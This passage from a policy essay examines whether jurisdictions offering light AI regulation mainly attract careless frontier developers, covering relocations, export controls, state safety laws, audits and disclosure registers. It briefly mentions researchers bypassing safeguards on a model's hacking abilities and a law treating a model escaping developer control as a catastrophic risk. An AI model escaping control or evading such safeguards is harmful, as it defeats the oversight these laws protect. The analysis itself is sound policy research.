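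Constantin contrasts Singapore's memorandum on safety with EU law, under which officials can demand documents and request access to frontier models. EU officials have struggled to get that access, including to Anthropic's Mythos. A developer might therefore like Singapore's arrangement partly because it is voluntary. But Anthropic also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and has called for governments to have the power to block dangerous deployments, so its choice of Singapore is poor evidence that it was avoiding scrutiny.

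### Energy, capital and rules in other places

The Gulf states have offered electricity and money on a scale that few others can match. In May 2025 OpenAI and several partners announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster of data centres in Abu Dhabi that the Emirati company G42 would build. The first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. OpenAI presented the project largely as a way to serve users across the region. In November 2025 xAI announced a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia with Humain, a company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Both projects need American export approval for their chips.

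Saudi Arabia has also tried to offer legal certainty. A draft law from April 2025 would let foreign governments and companies keep data centres in the kingdom under another country's law. This is nearly the opposite of Argentina's promise, because customers would remain under their own rules instead of escaping them.

In 2023 El Salvador exempted technology companies from income tax for 15 years, and in February 2025 it passed a law to promote AI and set up a national agency for it. The best-known result is a December 2025 contract in which xAI agreed to provide its chatbot, Grok, to more than a million pupils in the country's public schools. But xAI didn't move its headquarters or its training there.

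Several American states have passed laws that limit AI regulation or suspend it for some firms. Montana's "right to compute" law of April 2025 requires any state restriction on the private use of computing to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, such as public safety. Utah and Texas have created sandboxes that relax state rules for AI products. ElizaChat, a start-up with a mental health chatbot for teenagers, was the first firm to reach an agreement in Utah. Frontier AI developers have little need for such schemes. OpenAI's large data centre campus in Abilene, Texas, was under construction by the summer of 2024, a year before the state passed its sandbox law.

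### xAI in Memphis and Southaven

xAI has come closest to using a place's lighter rules, though they were rules about air pollution. In 2024 it turned a disused appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee, into a training centre with 100,000 specialised chips, and claimed to have done it in 122 days. The local grid couldn't supply enough power that quickly, so the company brought in gas turbines. Campaigners counted as many as 35 in the spring of 2025, none with an air permit. County officials had treated them as temporary equipment that didn't need one, and in July they granted a permit for 15.

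xAI then put turbines for a second training centre across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where officials also let them run temporarily without the usual permits. In January 2026 Mississippi's governor announced that the company would invest $20 billion in a data centre there, with exemptions from several state taxes.

xAI emphasised speed, and Memphis had an empty building, a willing city government and a connection to the grid. The exemption for the turbines was valuable because it saved time. A more cautious company might have waited for permits, so this part of the offer suited a developer in a hurry better than a patient one. But it tells us about xAI's attitude to air pollution, and the company would have faced much the same rules on AI in most other American states.

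### Manus and its Singapore address

Manus, which makes an AI agent that carries out tasks on a computer, did move its headquarters from China, where it was founded, to Singapore in mid-2025. It laid off most of its staff in China and relocated a core technical team. The company publicly attributed the layoffs to efficiency. Its position in China had become awkward, because its product relied on Claude, which Anthropic doesn't offer there, and the US government was examining an American venture fund's investment in the company.

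A Singapore address gave Manus access to foreign models, customers and capital. Larger Chinese companies benefit similarly. Constantin cites The Next Web's finding that OpenAI and Google sold advanced AI to Singapore-registered subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. American export controls apply to named companies and places, and Singapore isn't one of them. But Anthropic refuses to sell its frontier models to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries.

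These firms moved to avoid restrictions based on nationality, which is a poor guide to how carefully a firm works. The move did not free Manus from Chinese regulation. Meta agreed to buy the company in December 2025 for more than $2 billion, but in April 2026 the Chinese government prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it.

### How many developers have moved

No frontier AI developer is known to have moved its headquarters to another country. Manus did, but it builds on other companies' models. Within the United States, xAI became part of a Texas-based company when SpaceX bought it in February 2026. Musk had announced in 2024 that SpaceX would move its headquarters from California, citing a state law about schools and pupils' gender identity.

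Frontier AI developers have moved their training further than their headquarters, but mostly within the United States. xAI, originally based in California, trains its models in Tennessee and gave speed as the reason. OpenAI and xAI have announced large data centres in the Gulf, where they can get power and capital, but they haven't moved their main training there. Anthropic's expansions in London and Singapore and OpenAI's Singapore laboratory are additional offices, which the companies link to talent, customers and cooperation with governments.

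None of these developers has given lighter AI safety rules as a reason for a move. That is weak evidence on its own, since a company that wanted to avoid scrutiny would have little reason to say so. Where they have built is more informative, and so far they have chosen places where they could find electricity, money, staff or customers.

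## Would a light-touch bid mainly draw AI developers avoiding scrutiny?

Moving costs little for an online casino, which can buy a new licence and keep its website. A leading AI developer would probably spend far more on moving than it could save under lighter rules, and its home government might not let it leave.

### Which AI companies can move

Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an essay from an AI safety organisation, argues that the US president could stop a leading developer from leaving, without asking Congress. He could block it from taking controlled AI chips out of the country under the Export Administration Regulations, which count this as an export even if the chips keep the same owner. If there were an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, he could also use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to freeze assets and block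 transactions in which a foreigner has an interest, and a company could hardly move abroad without making such transactions.

A leading AI company couldn't leave secretly either. Smugglers often move chips in batches of a few thousand, but a leading developer would have to move millions, along with hundreds or thousands of staff. If it abandoned its chips and started again abroad, it would lose its American investors and access to nearly every large international bank. It would also struggle to buy new chips, because the manufacturers depend on American equipment and software. Redwood thinks the company would lose its place among the leaders as a result, unless it was already extremely far ahead.

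One unconvinced reader of the essay pointed out that the same government has let Nvidia sell chips to China, and that American companies already build data centres in the Middle East. Redwood answers that chip sales keep profits and jobs in the United States, while a developer's departure would not. Another reader argued that a company could move to Europe and keep using American data centres. The company would need to take its model's weights, the numbers that training produces, but this reader doubted that export controls cover them.

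In June 2026, the US government issued an order restricting foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models, which partly answers the second reader. The order covered use over the internet and applied even to foreigners working for Anthropic in the United States, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. Anthropic couldn't block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. If the company had moved its head office to London and left its computers in America, a similar order could have cut the head office off from the company's own models.

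The order's legal basis was doubtful. The Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, and a bill to let the department control remote access was still before Congress. One of Anthropic's customers sued. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. The episode shows that the government can act against a developer within days, but not that the courts would let it keep a company in the country for years.

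Redwood's argument is weaker for developers that are expanding than for those that are leaving. A developer that is about to build another data centre anyway may pay little extra to put it somewhere with lighter rules, as long as the US government approves the export of the chips. But a careful developer would pay just as little, so lighter rules would not necessarily attract a less careful mix of developers in this case.

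Smaller companies can leave more easily. A small laboratory that rents its chips can rent them in another country, though it still needs researchers and investors. A firm that adapts an open-weight model, which anyone can download, can work almost anywhere. A company run by AI agents would need little more than a legal address, a bank account and access to somebody else's model, so it could move about as easily as an online casino. The US president would have little reason to use emergency powers to stop any of these firms from leaving.

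Most of these mobile firms have no frontier safety law to escape. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York's RAISE Act doesn't cover companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that an earlier version covered some distilled models (small models trained to imitate larger ones), but legislators left them out of the final law. A careless firm with a small but dangerous distilled model can therefore stay in New York without being covered by the act.

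An AI-run company could have other reasons to want lighter rules, such as the rules Argentina proposes for non-human corporations. Of the companies that might accept a light-touch offer in AI, AI-run companies most resemble the shell companies and casinos that bought licences elsewhere.

### What a move would avoid

Four laws set most of the binding safety rules for frontier AI developers in Europe and the United States, and all four apply regardless of where a company has its headquarters.

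| Law | What brings a developer under it | Computing power used in training | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Placing a general-purpose model on the EU market | Over 10²⁵ operations for the strictest duties | Fines possible since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Training a frontier model | Over 10²⁶ operations | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Developing, deploying or operating a frontier model at least partly in the state | Over 10²⁶ operations | January 2027 |
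| Illinois SB 315 | The same activities in Illinois | Over 10²⁶ operations | January 2027, with the main duties from 2028 |

The EU's law covers companies that sell general-purpose models there "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union" (quoted in Mishcon de Reya, *Article 2 Scope*). It also covers foreign companies if people in the EU use the output of their AI systems. A developer that moved from San Francisco to Buenos Aires would still have to follow the European rules unless it gave up its European customers.

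The American laws are worded differently. The definitions in California's SB 53, reprinted in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), depend on how much computing power a developer uses and don't mention any place. New York's law applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York", according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. MultiState suggests that this limit could protect the law in court, because the US Constitution restricts how far a state can regulate business in other states. California's law, as written, therefore covers more but may be easier to challenge.

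Unlike a crypto firm, a developer of general-purpose AI models can't get a more lenient regulator by choosing Malta over Germany either, because the European Commission itself enforces the EU's rules on those models.

Location matters more for models that a developer uses but hasn't released. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, as Springlex's *Article 2 Scope* shows. The European Commission's *General FAQ* takes the view that internal use still counts if it is essential to a service for other people or affects the rights of people in the EU. New York's limit applies to each model separately, so the law would probably not cover a new model that a company trained and used entirely in Patagonia, even if New Yorkers used the company's older models.

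SB 53 defines a model escaping its developer's control as a catastrophic risk, and this could happen while the model is used only inside the company. California and Illinois require large developers to send officials summaries of their assessments of such risks, normally every three months. New York will also require quarterly summaries, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*.

A developer that wanted to run its newest models without reporting to anyone could gain from a country that had promised not to regulate AI. A careful developer would gain less, because it would assess the risks anyway and would save only the work of writing summaries. This is the clearest way a light-touch offer could cause adverse selection among developers of frontier models.

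For now, though, even a careless developer would save too little to justify moving billions of dollars' worth of equipment. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, the state laws that passed mostly match what the industry was already doing, while stricter proposals failed. Developers write their own safety frameworks. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million in all three states, which is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company that qualifies as a large developer.

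A light-touch bid would appeal more to careless developers if governments elsewhere demanded more. Illinois will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, which careless developers have more reason to dislike than careful ones. CSIS reports that in spring 2026 the White House briefly considered some form of government review before release, but settled for a voluntary scheme. A compulsory review could delay a product by months, and a developer that expected to fail would have the most to gain by avoiding it.

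### Arbitrage and fragmentation

Companies can also avoid rules without moving. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe AI regulation as a game in several steps. A government decides whether to regulate, and companies then comply or try to evade the rules. The government can tolerate evasion or step up enforcement, for example by applying its law to conduct abroad. A company that finds the result too costly can leave the market. Meta and Apple have delayed or withheld some of their latest AI models in Europe, citing legal uncertainty.

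Governments therefore face a trade-off, the main subject of Lancieri's longer article. If a country applies its rules only to companies based there, foreign companies can engage in regulatory arbitrage by serving its people from wherever the rules are loosest. If every country applies its rules to everyone who enters its market, companies can't escape that way, but they may have to build a different version of each model for each country or skip some countries. This fragmentation is expensive because developers save a great deal by selling one model worldwide.

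Common international rules could avoid both problems. Lancieri and colleagues doubt that governments will agree on them, because AI has become too important to national security and industrial policy. They expect countries to insist on their own rules on the issues that matter most to them and to cooperate selectively on the rest.

The scope clauses suggest that Europe and the three American states would rather risk some fragmentation than have rules that are easy to escape. Under such laws, a developer can most easily avoid a rule by launching late, or not at all, in the place that made it. A researcher who counted only relocated headquarters would miss these delayed or withheld launches.

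Lancieri and colleagues also treat the United States as a bidder. They read President Trump's January 2025 order, which withdrew several Biden-era safety measures, as a possible invitation to move operations there. Most of the leading Western developers were already American, so they had little to gain from Argentina's promise of light regulation. The theory is less useful for explaining what those companies can do in a dispute with their own government, because it includes the option of leaving a market but not the possibility that their home country would stop them.

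### Measuring how careful developers are

Testing for adverse selection requires a record of how careful each developer was before it moved. Researchers studying banks had supervisors' ratings and later failures to work with, but for AI developers they have only a few signed commitments and safety report cards.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and signing it is one way for a developer to show that it complies with the AI Act. Anthropic signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that Meta refused. Meta is also one of the companies that held back products in Europe. Its behaviour fits the idea that less careful developers avoid scrutiny, but also the idea that its lawyers were cautious about unclear rules. The AI Act's obligations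 still apply to developers that don't sign, and a signature doesn't show how well a company keeps its promises.

The independent ratings that CSIS cites are from 2025. In one, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, found that only three of seven companies reported substantial testing for dangerous capabilities such as helping terrorists with biological or cyber attacks. The Seoul Commitment Tracker graded companies on how well they had kept the voluntary safety promises they made in 2024, giving Anthropic a B− and the other leading developers a C or worse.

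These ratings depend heavily on what companies publish, so a developer that tests thoroughly but publishes little may score badly. The raters also choose which practices to count. Nobody has yet shown that a higher grade predicts fewer accidents. With only seven companies, one unusual case could reverse any pattern.

Outsiders can't always tell even which models a law covers. According to CSIS, public estimates from the research group Epoch AI put three models above 10²⁶ operations as of May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. Other developers had probably passed that level without publishing the figures.

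Britain, Austria and Singapore have courted Anthropic, which has the best grade on the Seoul tracker. It attracted them mainly because it was a leading developer in a dispute with its own government, so their interest is only weak support for Morrison and White's theory.

### Good reasons to leave

A careful developer might move to escape arbitrary government. Chatham House's *Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) describes how the dispute began over Anthropic's refusal to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons. A few months later, the government issued an export order that covered only Anthropic's models. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the order's breadth unprecedented and notes speculation that the government was singling the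 company out. The government did not publish the order or explain why it applied only to Anthropic.

Yet the order was also a kind of safety scrutiny. It followed reports that researchers had bypassed the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models shared them. If Anthropic had left the country that summer, its supporters could have said it was fleeing arbitrary power, and its critics could have said it was dodging a safety order.

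A developer in that position most needs predictable law. A light-touch offer provides it only if companies expect the next government to keep the promise.

Careful developers, like the start-up in the earlier example, may also prefer light rules because they cost less to follow. But the American frontier laws would add little to that start-up's costs, because their heaviest duties fall only on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, which can afford lawyers. Cost is a stronger reason in Europe, where some basic duties start at 10²³ training operations, a thousandth of the American threshold. A government that exempted small European laboratories from paperwork could attract many careful ones, but exempting the largest developers from risk assessments would be hard to justify on grounds of cost.

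### Threats to leave

A light-touch offer could weaken rules elsewhere even if no developer accepts it. Regulators may cut their standards because they can't tell which threats to move are real, as in Cañón Salazar and colleagues' model. An offer from Buenos Aires gives every developer a more credible threat to use in Washington, Brussels or Sacramento.

AI companies have used such threats. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the company would stop operating in the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, then still a draft. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave. He had threatened to give up customers, which is more credible than threatening to relocate because no American export law prevents it. Redwood argues that leading developers can no longer bargain with the US government by threatening to relocate, but that is true only if officials believe the government could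 and would stop them.

A developer can move from California to Texas without anyone's permission. The move wouldn't exempt it from New York's law while it had customers there, and might not exempt it from California's, but California would lose jobs and tax revenue. State legislators might therefore respond to a developer's threat to leave even if leaving would do little to change its legal obligations.

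Lobbying has already softened several proposals without any company moving. New York's legislators removed compulsory outside evaluations from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition, CSIS reports, and California's bill lost a similar requirement. Nobody has shown that threats to leave caused these changes. To find out, a researcher would have to compare drafts with final laws and examine what companies told legislators in between. That may be more useful than waiting for a developer to relocate.

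### Which safeguards would work for AI

Host-market rules carry over best to AI, and the main AI laws already use them. They should work for a developer that sells its models to businesses, because it needs contracts, payments and usually a local sales office. They will work less well against a group that posts model weights online, since people can copy the files and run them without dealing with the group again. They also can't fully cover a developer's internal use of its models, because there may be no customers in the host market.

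Gatekeepers such as cloud providers could help with internal use. Banks paid little attention to risk in the shell company experiments, but there are thousands of banks, while only a few companies can supply enough chips to train a frontier model. Microsoft, Amazon and Google run most of the data centres that American developers rent. A rule could require them to identify large customers and refuse those that hadn't filed a safety framework. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have made operators of computing clusters check their customers, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. SB 53 and the RAISE Act place duties only on developers. The three companies also have a conflict of interest, because Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic.

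The Illinois audit is the closest AI equivalent of a bank examination. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the auditor must have access to unredacted documents, that neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and that the fee can't depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as companies on London's AIM market choose and pay their advisers. Few firms have the expertise to do these audits, and an auditor that wants to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient. That reason would disappear if a public authority assigned the auditors.

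A ban on changing regulators during enforcement would be harder to copy. American bank supervisors can agree not to accept each other's troubled banks because they answer to the same Congress, but Argentina and the United States have no such agreement. American export controls could have a similar effect by keeping a developer in the country, but the president could use them against a careful company as easily as against a careless one.

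Substance requirements would be almost pointless for frontier developers, because their data centres would easily meet them. They could matter for AI-run companies if officials interviewed the human representative and asked who can switch the agents off.

Two other safeguards have no good equivalent for AI yet. Japan protected FTX's customers by making the exchange keep their assets separate, but a dangerous AI model could harm people who have never dealt with its developer. Compulsory insurance or a large bond might compensate some of them, but $1 billion in damage, one of the state laws' thresholds for a catastrophe, would exhaust most policies. Europe can rank ship registers because it inspects many ships, but a country with two frontier developers will never have enough cases for a similar ranking.

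### What a host government should publish

Much of the uncertainty about Estonia, Malta and Curaçao comes from missing records of who applied. A government now bidding for AI companies could avoid this at little cost by recording who applies.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version from before the governor signed it, requires each large developer to report its business names, main address and offices in the state. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns 5 per cent or more, or did in the previous five years. The state must publish a list of the developers that have filed, but not their contact details. Developers share the cost of running the scheme, so the state makes no profit by attracting more of them.

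That would show who came, but a test for adverse selection also needs to show who was turned away and what each company had done before. A host government should publish:

- every application, including refusals and withdrawals, with dates and reasons
- where the company and its main owners operated before, and any penalties or open investigations there
- which concessions the company received, with exemptions from safety rules listed separately from tax breaks and electricity
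- whether the company trains or uses unreleased models in the country, and who has tested them
- serious incidents after arrival, including those that involved only internal use

Officials would have to withhold some of these records until an investigation ended, and they could keep technical details of a weakness secret until the company had fixed it. To allow a comparison, other governments would need to publish similar records for companies that stayed.

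The evidence on frontier developers would be a handful of case histories, but a popular register of AI-run companies could contain thousands of names within a year or two. That would be enough to compare the owners' past bankruptcies and penalties with those of people who start ordinary companies. The government would have to collect that information at registration. Estonia surveyed its crypto firms only after more than three years of licensing, when many of the companies that had held licences were already gone.
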